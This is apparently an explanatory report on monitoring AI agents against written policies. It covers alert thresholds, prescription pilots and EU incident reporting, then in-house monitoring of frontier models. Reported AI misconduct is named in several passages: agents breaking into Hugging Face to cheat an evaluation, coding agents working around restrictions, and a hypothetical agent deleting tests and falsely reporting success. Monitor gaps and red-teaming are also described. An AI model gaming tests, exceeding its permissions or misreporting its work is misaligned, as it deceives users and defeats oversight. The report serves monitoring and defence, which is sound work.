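Rules that count steps can give the wrong result when events are missing from the monitor's input. In one of Ferrando's tests, an agent may repair a system only if someone approved the repair within the last six steps. If an engineer filters out routine diagnostic events, an approval that is ten steps old may appear to be only five steps old, and the monitor will accept it.

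Many existing logs don't record the events needed to check such rules. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five rules, such as "delete only after approval", to recorded runs from public security tests. The recordings rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so in practice the rules flagged any action of a risky type. On one benchmark, they flagged 70 percent of successful attacks but also 29 percent of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts.

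### When the formula replaces the norm

The formula also has to express the rule correctly. Alamdari and colleagues wrote their formulas by hand for the cooking and science games, while the logistics rules already existed in a formal planning language that software could convert. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students and researchers who had already encountered LTL. Both groups misunderstood it in similar ways, and translating English into LTL caused the most errors. The idea for the study came from a talk on robot planning, where the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL and hardly anyone noticed.

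ContrAgent uses a language model to draft the formulas, then translates them back into English for a person to review. Xiao and colleagues tested only rules that people had inspected and left the accuracy of fully automatic translation to future work.

A correct formula can still contain a vague fact. One example from Alamdari and colleagues is a rule that an agent must warmly greet the customer and give its identification number before discussing anything else. LTL handles "before" exactly, but the labeller still has to classify the greeting as warm or not. The verdict looks as precise as one about payments, but it depends on the kind of judgement that language-model judges disagree about.

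Alamdari and colleagues also warn of the "Formalism Trap", a term from 2019 for formal definitions that fail to capture the social concepts they represent. Suppose a bank's policy promises customers a fair hearing before it closes their accounts, and engineers turn this into the rule "not closed until the customer has replied". An agent could send a vague message, receive the reply "What is this about?" and close the account a second later. TRAC would correctly report that the rule was satisfied. To catch this, the bank has to compare some of the traces that satisfy the rule with the original policy, as well as investigating violations.

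## Thresholds, human review and intervention after an alert

When a check flags that the bank's agent is about to close an account without a fair hearing, software or a person has to respond. The response can range from logging the alert to switching the agent off. The bank has to decide most of this in advance, because a guardrail may have only milliseconds to act.

### Log, warn, block, escalate or stop

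For the purchasing agent, the responses might look like this:

| Response | What happens | When the company might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The action goes ahead, and the verdict joins the trace | An order lacks a reference number |
| Warn | The action goes ahead, and the agent or its owner gets a message | Spending reaches 80 percent of the monthly budget |
| Block | The software refuses the action | The vendor isn't on the approved list |
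| Escalate | The action waits for a person's decision | Armchairs are going to an employee's flat |
| Stop | The agent loses access to its tools until someone restores it | The agent tries ten unapproved vendors in a minute |

A missing reference number does so little harm that a log entry is enough, even if it happens every day. The response to a more severe breach depends largely on whether the company can undo the action. The company can cancel an order for chairs the next morning, so a review after the fact may be good enough. It may never recover a payment to a fraudster, so the software has to hold the payment before it goes out.

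Whether a person can take part in the decision depends on how urgent it is. An order for armchairs can wait a day for a manager's approval, but if an agent is deleting hundreds of files a second, the software has to stop it first and notify someone afterwards.

Escalation also needs a default action for when no reviewer responds. An unapproved furniture order should probably lapse, but a request for an ambulance should probably go through. Stopping an agent is risky too, since it may have taken money out of one account and not yet paid it into another. When a check predicts a breach, as TRAC can, there is time for milder steps, such as reminding the agent of the rule.

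One system can use several of these responses. In Utah, the health technology company Doctronic runs an AI that renews existing prescriptions. It logs every decision and sends cases outside preset limits back to people, according to PYMNTS's *Utah Tests Allowing AI to OK Prescription Refills Without Physician Signoff*. Hard stops prevent it from dispensing controlled substances, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page.

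### Why most alerts about rare violations are false

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and 100 of them break a rule. A check has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent.

violations flagged = 100 × 0.90 = 90

compliant actions flagged = 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

precision = 90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

The check raises about 111 false alerts for every real one. Its 99 percent accuracy across all actions means little, because a check that never flagged anything would be right 99.99 percent of the time.

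Low precision doesn't always make blocking a mistake. If the two kinds of error have known costs, blocking is worthwhile when:

precision × cost of a violation > (1 − precision) × cost of a wrongful block

If a wrongful block wastes EUR 20 of staff time and 0.9 percent of alerts are real violations, blocking wastes an average of about EUR 20 per alert. It prevents an average loss of EUR 45 per alert when a violation costs EUR 5,000, and EUR 4.50 when it costs EUR 500. The company should block in the first case and choose a milder intervention in the second. This calculation leaves out the harm to people whose legitimate requests the software refuses, which is harder to price.

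### Adding a second check

The company can run a second check on the flagged actions only. Suppose it has the same error rates.

| | Violations | Compliant actions | Share that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged once | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flagged twice | 81 | 100 | 45% |

At two minutes per alert, people would need about 336 hours to review a day's alerts from one check, but only six hours to review the actions that both checks flag. The second check handles about 10,000 actions instead of a million, so it can be much slower and more expensive. OpenAI similarly uses small classifiers to choose what a larger model processes.

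But the second check also misses nine more violations, and it never receives the ten that the first check missed. A third such check would leave about 73 real cases and one false alarm. The company would then have almost no false alarms, but it would miss more than a quarter of the violations.

These figures assume that the checks make independent errors, meaning that once we know whether an action is a violation, the first check's verdict doesn't help predict the second's. If the second check is a copy of the first, it flags the same 10,089 actions, and precision stays at 0.9 percent.

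Precision also drops sharply when the two checks share only some of their errors. Suppose a tenth of the false alarms come from deliveries to home addresses, which both checks always misclassify as private purchases. The second check keeps all 1,000 of those alerts, along with 90 of the others. The company gets 1,090 false alarms instead of 100, and precision falls from 45 to about 7 percent.

This kind of overlap is likely when both checks are language models that read the same policy and trace. In He and colleagues' test of the principles behind Claude, all five judges tended to read rules too broadly, so one judge would probably confirm many of another's false alarms. Flagged actions are also harder to judge than average, because the first check has already cleared the obviously innocent ones.

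If the two checks instead share a blind spot for violations, and both miss the same ten in every 100, the second still confirms the other 90. But a company that raises an alarm when *either* check flags a violation, hoping to miss only one in 100, will still miss ten. An attacker who finds the blind spot can get past both checks every time.

Giving the checks different evidence helps. One might read the order's text while the other compares the vendor's account number with the bank's records. The company can also test for overlap by running the second check on actions that the first wrongly flagged. If the second check flags far more than 1 percent of them, the errors aren't independent.

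### Where to set the threshold

Many checks return a score, and the company chooses how high the score must be to raise an alert. The example below shows what that choice might look like for the same million actions, using invented numbers and assuming each alert takes two minutes to review.

| Alert if the score exceeds | Violations flagged (of 100) | False alarms | Review hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
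| 0.50 | 97 | 50,000 | 1,670 |
| 0.70 | 90 | 10,000 | 336 |
| 0.90 | 70 | 1,000 | 36 |
| 0.99 | 40 | 50 | 3 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 flags 20 more violations and adds about 15 hours of review for each one. Lowering it further to 0.50 flags another seven, with about 190 hours of review for each. That much review would be clearly excessive for missing reference numbers but may well be worthwhile for lethal drug doses.

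The table also assumes that people review every alert. Four reviewers working eight hours each can handle 960 alerts a day. With the threshold at 0.90, they review about nine tenths of the alerts and find roughly 63 violations. At 0.70, they review less than a tenth, and if they pick alerts at random, they find only about nine violations. A more sensitive check can therefore result in reviewers finding fewer violations. Sorting the alerts by score and severity largely avoids this, because reviewers then start with the most important ones.

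A company can use several thresholds at once. It might block anything that scores above 0.99, send anything between 0.90 and 0.99 to a person for review, and log everything above 0.50 for later analysis.

Real companies rarely have such a table. Participants in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues describe wanted to know how to set a baseline for normal performance and how far a system may deviate from it before someone has to intervene. They also complained that they lacked reliable correct answers to compare a system's outputs with.

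Missed violations are especially hard to count. In the example with 90 percent recall, ten violations are hidden among almost 990,000 unflagged actions. If staff read a random 10,000 of those actions, they have about a 10 percent chance of finding any of the ten. A company can instead plant known violations and count how many the check flags, but real violations may be harder to spot than the ones its engineers thought of.

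### Reviewers who stop looking

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts as false ones pile up. At a precision of 0.9 percent, a reviewer who dismisses every alert without reading it is right 99.1 percent of the time. Even diligent reviewers can develop alert fatigue, because they learn from experience that the next alert is almost certainly false.

Rao and colleagues report a related concern from their workshops, that users will ignore automatic requests for feedback, such as pop-up surveys, or answer only when they are unhappy. This is practitioners' opinion about users, so a company can't use it to estimate how quickly its own reviewers will tire. The NIST report also treats how to balance automated and human-checked monitoring as an open question. Participants pointed out that human review raises costs and that qualified people are hard to hire.

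Reviewers' mistakes add to those of the checks. If the two checks send reviewers 81 of 100 violations and tired reviewers recognise 80 percent of them, the company acts on about 65. The company can measure how often reviewers miss violations by planting known ones among the alerts, much as airport software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice.

People can also trust software too much, a tendency known as automation bias. This is the bigger danger when the software recommends an action for a person to approve, because the recommendation is usually right and agreeing takes one click.

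### Utah's staged review of acne prescriptions

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 relies on that kind of approval at first and then gradually removes it. Nolla Health's AI issues first prescriptions for acne to adults, with three stages of physician review, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported for Becker's Hospital Review. The stages are:

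1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. From then on, a physician reviews a sample every week.

(Accounts differ slightly on the counting. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, gives the limits in prescriptions instead of patients.)

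Reviewing the AI's prescriptions after they are issued is easier to defend in the Utah pilot than it would be for most medicines. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and patients with severe acne must see a human doctor. A physician who finds a mistake the next day can usually tell the patient to stop using the treatment.

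Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations in real cases. That may reflect the AI's accuracy, but some of the agreement may be automation bias if the clinicians saw its recommendation before making up their own minds. Physicians in the first stage could record their own choice before seeing the AI's, at least for some patients. The figure also doesn't distinguish a disagreement about two equally good creams from a dangerous mistake.

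A hundred patients can reveal common problems but not rare ones. An AI that made a serious mistake in 3 percent of cases would still have about a 5 percent chance of making none in 100 patients. An AI with a 0.6 percent rate of serious mistakes would have about the same chance of making none in 500 patients.

Doctronic's prescription renewal pilot started in January 2026. A physician has to verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and later reviews cover a random sample of about 10 percent, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting by class makes sense because good results with one type of drug are weak evidence about another.

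Random samples are better at finding frequent errors than rare ones. If five prescriptions in a week contain a serious mistake, a 10 percent sample has a 41 percent chance of including at least one of them. Over four such weeks the chance rises to 88 percent, but by then 20 patients have received a faulty prescription.

About three months after its launch, Doctronic's pilot was still in the phase where a clinician authorises every request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had heard of no serious safety incidents by then. Doctronic had analysed cases where the AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and rated the risk in each as minor to moderate. These ratings are more useful than an agreement rate alone, although the company assigned them itself.

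Nolla also does most of its own monitoring. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company "fully responsible" for that monitoring and says the state doesn't endorse the technology. Nolla's chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. But the agreement lets outside auditors vetted by the state receive de-identified patient data, which they could use to check whether the reviewing physicians miss errors.

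### Serious incidents under Article 73

Some alerts lead to a legal duty to tell the authorities. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm, which Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* lists:

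- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives these time limits, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
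|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" of laws that protect people's collective interests | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report immediately once it has established that the system caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. If time is short, it may send an incomplete report and finish it later. If the provider doesn't answer a deployer within 24 hours, it counts as unreachable and the deployer takes over the provider's duties, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

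Like Article 72, Article 73 will have little effect until the high-risk rules start in December 2027. The Commission published draft guidance in September 2025, and Latvia's central bank still listed it as a draft after the July 2026 revision of the Act.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and an alert is triggered because the software shortlists far fewer women than men. If the logs are complete, staff can use them to find out when the gap passed the limit, which model version was running and which applicants were affected. But the alert doesn't prove that the company has broken equality law. A lawyer has to consider whether the difference has a legitimate explanation, and someone has to find out whether employers followed the rankings.

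A log may also show that a system gave a wrong instruction without showing whether anyone was physically hurt, or how badly. People may disagree about what counts as serious, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies the difficulty of applying that threshold uniformly as a key problem with the reporting rules. An incident can also happen without any alert, for example when advice that broke none of the company's rules harms a patient.

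It is less clear whether an alert makes a provider "aware" of an incident and so starts the reporting period, a question the draft guidance addresses. If every alert counted, the check with 0.9 percent precision would start about 10,000 reporting periods a day. But a provider that left a correct alert unread for a month would have a weak excuse for reporting late. It is safer to record when the alert arrived, when a person confirmed the harm and when that person judged a causal link likely, and to plan as if the reporting period began on the earliest of these dates.

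After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Automatically retraining a model after an alert could break this rule by replacing the version that investigators need to examine, so the pipeline should save the old model, its settings and its logs before changing anything.

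## How AI companies monitor their own models against written policies

A bank or hospital usually monitors a model that another company built. The companies that develop the most capable models also have to monitor them in-house, where agents write code and run experiments long before any customer uses the models. These companies publish two kinds of document that could guide this monitoring. A safety framework sets out what the company must do when a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. A model specification (model spec) describes how a model should behave. Developers around the world now publish specs, although *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds little independent guidance on how to write one.

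### Commitments that depend on a threshold

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also reduce the risks during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends the safeguards.

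A company could turn part of this into a rule that no model rated High may go to customers before someone has approved its safeguards. A program can check that from the rating, the approval and the release date, but people have to judge whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. That judgement can be slow, because a model reaches such a threshold once, while a check on its behaviour may run millions of times a day.

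People also have to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and they may have to act before they are sure. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) recounts that in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation.

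OpenAI responded by tightening its research environments and increasing monitoring of its models' written reasoning. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and started work on a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A rule that required a confirmed rating would not have triggered any of these steps, so a policy file should probably list a separate response for preliminary evidence.

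OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. The company presents it as an explanation of how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). The framework defines loss of control partly as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A company can test its ability to shut down a model with a timed drill.

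The definition also covers autonomous conduct that would be a crime, such as theft or extortion, if a person did it. This is much harder to check, because theft normally requires dishonest intent, and an agent that moves money out of the wrong account may have misread a number. A monitor could flag every unauthorised transfer and leave a lawyer to decide whether it would count as theft.

The framework lists post-release monitoring as one source for OpenAI's risk assessments. A flagged action can therefore count both as a possible breach and as evidence of what the model can do.

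### The Model Spec's five values

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the reason: models now take more consequential actions, and they need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. The guidance follows five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises roughly as follows:

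- Faithfulness to human intent: understand what people are trying to do and help them do it, with a chain of command for conflicting instructions.
- Harm minimisation: respect firm safety boundaries and take account of foreseeable consequences.
- Honesty and transparency: be truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure of.
- Human agency: strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.
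- Care: attend to the people affected, follow social and professional norms, and do work that people can rely on.

OpenAI also dropped much of the detailed style guidance. Any shift from rules to judgement is smaller than the new headings suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that the red lines were the same, the chain of command was essentially the same, and the document still consisted of rules for action. OpenAI cut back sections on loving humanity and being curious, which Mowshowitz regrets, and he doesn't accept that they were matters of style. These cuts matter little for monitoring, because it would be hard to write a check for curiosity.

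The chain of command in OpenAI's Model Spec determines how much of the trace a check has to read. Only OpenAI can set root-level rules, through the Spec itself. Users can explicitly override user-level rules, and even an implicit signal from the user can override a guideline. A check on a root-level rule can often work from the action alone. A check on a user-level rule also needs the user's instructions, and a check on a guideline needs any implicit signals of what the user prefers.

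For example, the revision moved the duty to control and communicate side effects from root level to user level. Suppose an agent tidying a project folder changes a shared calendar without mentioning it. Before a judge can call this a breach, it has to check whether any instruction waived the duty. If the user wrote "don't bother me with details" an hour earlier, the judge has to decide whether that counts as a waiver.

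### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. The 37-page *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* should guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The draft bans certain actions outright, and the company has asked for feedback on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

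Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training when THE Journal wrote about it.

A ranking like this makes a judge's work easier because it settles in advance which of two conflicting goals should take priority. Suppose an agent can't finish a sales report without a database it isn't allowed to open. Under the draft, the agent should report that it failed. The check is simple, since any query to that database is a breach.

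The company would also have to change how it scores its agents. If a dashboard counts only finished reports, an agent that stopped to obey the rule ranks below one that broke it and finished. Recording "stopped because of a rule" as a separate result would fix this.

### Which sentences are crisp enough

Here are rough ratings of some requirements from the two documents against Koch's criteria for runtime checks. Another team might rate some of them differently.

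| Requirement | Source | Suitability for a check | What the check would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | Microsoft's draft | High | The time of the halt order and of the model's last action |
| Do not get around a prohibition by delegating | Model Spec | High to medium | Linked traces for all the agents that worked on the task |
| Treat side effects as real, even in an apparent simulation, unless told otherwise | Model Spec | Medium | A list of actions that count as side effects |
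| Fail a task rather than work around the rules | Microsoft's draft | Medium | The rules that applied, and a judge that can recognise a workaround |
| Help users reflect, but leave the decision to them | Model Spec | Low | The user's history and wishes |
| Act with care | Model Spec | Low | A definition of care for each kind of work |

The requirements at the top name an event that either happened or didn't. "Act with care" could still be turned into useful checks in a narrow setting. In a pharmacy, care might include comparing each new prescription with the patient's recorded allergies, and a program can confirm that the comparison took place. But somebody has to write that rule, and it would be useless for an agent that translates novels.

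### How judgement changes a verdict

One example in the Spec is an angry email that the sender may regret. The model may raise that possibility when appropriate, but it must not treat its prediction of the user's decision as the actual decision.

Suppose someone dictates a furious resignation letter at midnight and tells the agent to send it. If the rule is to follow instructions literally, the check only has to confirm that the letter was sent. The Spec allows the agent to ask first whether the user would rather wait until morning. A judge can easily tell whether the agent sent the letter once the user confirmed. It is harder to tell whether the question was appropriate, because that depends on what the user said about the job last week, and perhaps on whether they have asked the agent to stop second-guessing them.

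The Spec's new subsection on context covers earlier conversations and memories for this reason. Considering them means that a judge needs more private material to reach a verdict, and that the same reply can be right for one user and wrong for another. A test by He and colleagues of the principles behind Claude suggests that judges will often disagree about such questions.

There is also a good argument for judgement. A judge given the reason a bank promises its customers a fair hearing might flag an account closure that follows the rule's wording but not its purpose.

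A company can use narrow rules for anything that blocks an action and broader judgement for reviews afterwards. An inconsistent verdict does less damage in a review because it doesn't stop anyone's work. Such verdicts may still be good enough to compare versions of a model. If a judge flags 4 percent of conversations with one model for overriding users' decisions and 7 percent with the next, the increase is evidence that the next model does this more often, even if many individual verdicts are wrong, as long as the judge and the mix of conversations stayed the same.

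A team can test a judge on the examples in a spec by comparing its verdicts with the official answers. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the revision is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. If so, a judge could get them all right and the team still wouldn't know how it handles a difficult case like the midnight letter.

A team that monitors against the updated Spec should also expect many flags at first. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the update, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). The first month's results would mostly measure this known gap, so it makes sense to record them as a baseline and raise alarms only when the rate of flags rises.

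### OpenAI's first monitor for coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitors the coding agents its own staff use. A language-model judge, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews each session after it ends, including the agent's tool calls and internal reasoning. It refers a case to people if the agent's behaviour seems inconsistent with the user's intent or with OpenAI's internal security and compliance rules (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). OpenAI said the more serious cases reached a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

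This is monitoring rather than a guardrail, since the judge reads the session only after it ends. The judge also has an unusually full record, because OpenAI runs its own models and can log their reasoning.

OpenAI also ran several monitors over each session, some of them based on older models, which makes shared errors less likely.

The most common problem in the March findings was overeagerness. Agents sometimes worked around restrictions to complete the user's task, especially when the request inadvertently encouraged it. Some tried to upload files to the public internet. At that point, OpenAI had found no evidence of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation, and no real cases of sabotage or of models deliberately underperforming.

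In one unusual case, after an automated process had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, the agent began to reply with commands for its supposed user to run, including one that would have deleted files. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to manipulate anyone. A monitor can show what the agent wrote, but why it did so is still a matter of interpretation, and the right fix depends on the reason. The company can limit repeated requests if repetition confuses the agent, but it has to change the training if the agent ignores restrictions to please the user.

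### Layers of review

By October, OpenAI had built a layered monitoring system. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the system is meant to detect misalignment and unauthorised behaviour early enough for people to intervene before an incident escalates. The paper lists four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. The table gives the layers in OpenAI's order and describes what each kind of check typically does.

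| Layer | What such a check reads | What it can pass on | Why a company would want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | Numbers inside the model while it works | A score | Fast and cheap enough to run all the time |
| 1. Model-based reviewer | The session's messages, tool calls and reasoning | A verdict with a reason | Can apply a written policy to the whole session |
| 2. Investigative agent | The flagged session and any records it looks up | A verdict backed by evidence | Can settle questions that the session alone leaves open |
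| 3. Automated investigation | Related sessions and system records | An account of what happened and how far it spread | Saves responders hours of searching |
| Human response | The evidence gathered so far | A decision | Someone has to take responsibility |

Activation probes differ most from the other checks. As a language model works, it produces large sets of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns which patterns in those numbers accompany a particular behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, found a clear internal signal of reward hacking, which means collecting the reward for a task without properly doing it. Goodfire's probes can detect this signal in real time and at scale.

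Engineers choose the behaviour a probe should detect and train it on examples they select rather than the policy's text, so the probe can be traced to a written rule only if they record which rule it covers. If a company changes its definition of cheating, a reviewer can apply the new wording immediately, but the probe may need new examples and more training.

A hypothetical example shows how the layers could work together. A programmer asks an agent to fix a program that fails three tests. The agent deletes the tests and reports success.

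1. A probe returns a high score for reward hacking while the agent is still working.
2. The reviewer reads the session and finds that the agent deleted the tests, although the user had asked for a repair. It can't tell whether the tests were out of date.
3. The investigative agent opens the project's history and finds that a colleague added the tests the day before.
4. A wider investigation finds the same behaviour in 14 other sessions, all with the same model version.
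5. A member of staff restores the tests, warns the programmers concerned and withdraws that version.

Each step can pass on only some of its cases to the next, so the slower and more expensive steps handle fewer cases. The people at the last step also receive a file of evidence instead of just a score.

### Testing the monitors

OpenAI checked its March system against reports from its own employees. The monitor had flagged everything the employees independently reported, along with other behaviour. That was encouraging, but employees notice only some of what agents do.

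According to the October account, OpenAI also tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and uses red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat a system. Recorded incidents show whether the monitors would catch a known problem if it happened again, which is especially useful after a change to a monitor's instructions. Simulated attacks cover events that haven't happened yet. Auditing current traffic can reveal problems in sessions that no monitor flagged, and gives the best idea of how the monitoring system performs on ordinary work.

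An outside review, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), found gaps in the coverage of the version of the system that existed up to 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI says it has since fixed all the gaps that affect its production safeguards, but the nonprofit METR has not verified this.

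OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes monitoring alongside two other methods. Static evaluations give every model the same prepared tests so the company can compare versions, and adversarial auditing searches for bad behaviour. Monitoring adds evidence from work that nobody set up as a test, which matters because prepared tests cover only situations their designers thought of, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

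### Halt orders, safety cases and reviews

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out controls for three stages: research, use by staff and public release.

OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research jobs, a central system can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

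The 35-second limit is among the easiest commitments in these documents to check. A program would need only two timestamps to confirm that no output appeared more than 35 seconds after a halt order. OpenAI could run regular drills and publish the slowest result. The limit counts from the order, so the full response time also depends on how quickly someone decides to give it. An automatic stop removes that decision for clear events, such as contact with the internet, but a person still has to judge ambiguous behaviour.

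OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal. Aviation and nuclear power already use them, but OpenAI thinks the same rigour is harder to reach for AI because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

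Monitoring can keep a safety case up to date. Suppose a safety case claims that a training run can't reach the internet. The evidence might include the network settings, the results of the containment tests and a month of monitoring records. If an engineer later changes the settings, part of that evidence no longer applies, even though the document hasn't changed. A program that compares the current settings with the documented ones can alert the person responsible for the claim.

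OpenAI requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A program can confirm that each review came before the wider access, just as it can check that payment came before shipping, but it can't tell whether the reviewers took the evidence seriously.

### Training on a policy and checking against it

A company can use a written policy to train a model, which makes breaches less likely, or to check the model's behaviour, which can reveal the breaches that still happen. Public descriptions of model specs mostly concern training. OpenAI trains its models to respect the boundaries in its Model Spec, and Microsoft intends its code to guide the development of future models.

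Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the values and behaviour the company wants from the model, gives the reasons for them, and directly shapes the model in training (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the constitution, which is a good reason to check them.

Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules for action. Character is difficult to monitor because a single reply is weak evidence of it. The constitution's reasons for its principles might help, though, because they give a judge some guidance on how to interpret each one.

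OpenAI's March system is the clearest public example of monitoring based on a written policy. Its judge compares behaviour with the user's intent, which is also the foundation of the revised Spec, and with the company's security and compliance rules. Those rules are internal, so outsiders can't trace a verdict to the policy sentence it applies.

A company could publish a register that lists each sentence of its policy, the check that covers it and the latest test results. The entry for "accept shutdown" might show the slowest shutdown time from last month's drills. The entry for "act with care" might show that there is no automated check and that staff read 200 conversations a week instead.

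## Who owns the checks, who audits them and how they stay current

A register of policy sentences and their checks goes out of date quickly. An entry that was right in March may be wrong by June because the policy changed, the supplier updated the model, or an engineer adjusted a threshold. Organisations often haven't decided who is responsible for noticing.

### What practitioners told NIST

The NIST report by Rao and colleagues is the broadest survey of these organisational problems. In April and May 2025, NIST held three workshops with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. It also reviewed 87 papers. The report sorts the material into six categories of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

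Participants repeatedly asked who should monitor a system and who has to fix what the monitoring finds. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" An alert is of little use if it goes to a team without the authority to stop the system.

They also described several reasons why organisations monitor too little:

- Monitoring is expensive, and customers may not pay extra for it.
- An organisation with too few AI experts may have blind spots and be overconfident about what it covers.
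- Competition rewards companies that release products quickly.
- Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and much of the relevant information is proprietary, which makes the problem of scattered logs worse.
- Rules differ between jurisdictions and keep changing.

Compliance monitoring made up a smaller share of the material than most other categories. Participants mostly raised difficulties about what to monitor for compliance, whereas for functionality they mostly raised difficulties about how to monitor it. Given the error rates of language-model judges, working out how to monitor compliance is probably harder than this suggests, and perhaps few participants had got far enough to find out. Some said that many organisations don't even monitor for breaches of their own terms of service.

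All of this is reported opinion. NIST worked from notes instead of recordings, and it didn't measure how often unclear responsibility or a tight budget leads to a missed violation. The workshops also took place before companies used agents as widely as they do now.

### Engineers, policy owners and auditors

It is sensible for engineers to build each check, policy staff to be responsible for what it means, and auditors to test it. Koch's sorting method already assigns each requirement an owner, such as the procurement department for the purchasing agent. The agent's rule that purchases above EUR 5,000 need approval raises different questions for engineers, policy staff and auditors.

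| Question | Who should answer it |
|---|---|
| Do two departments' orders to the same vendor count as one purchase? | Policy owner |
| How does the program add up orders placed within a week? | Engineer |
| Does the check catch split orders that its builders didn't think of? | Auditor |
| May the alert threshold rise because reviewers are overloaded? | Policy owner, using the engineers' figures |

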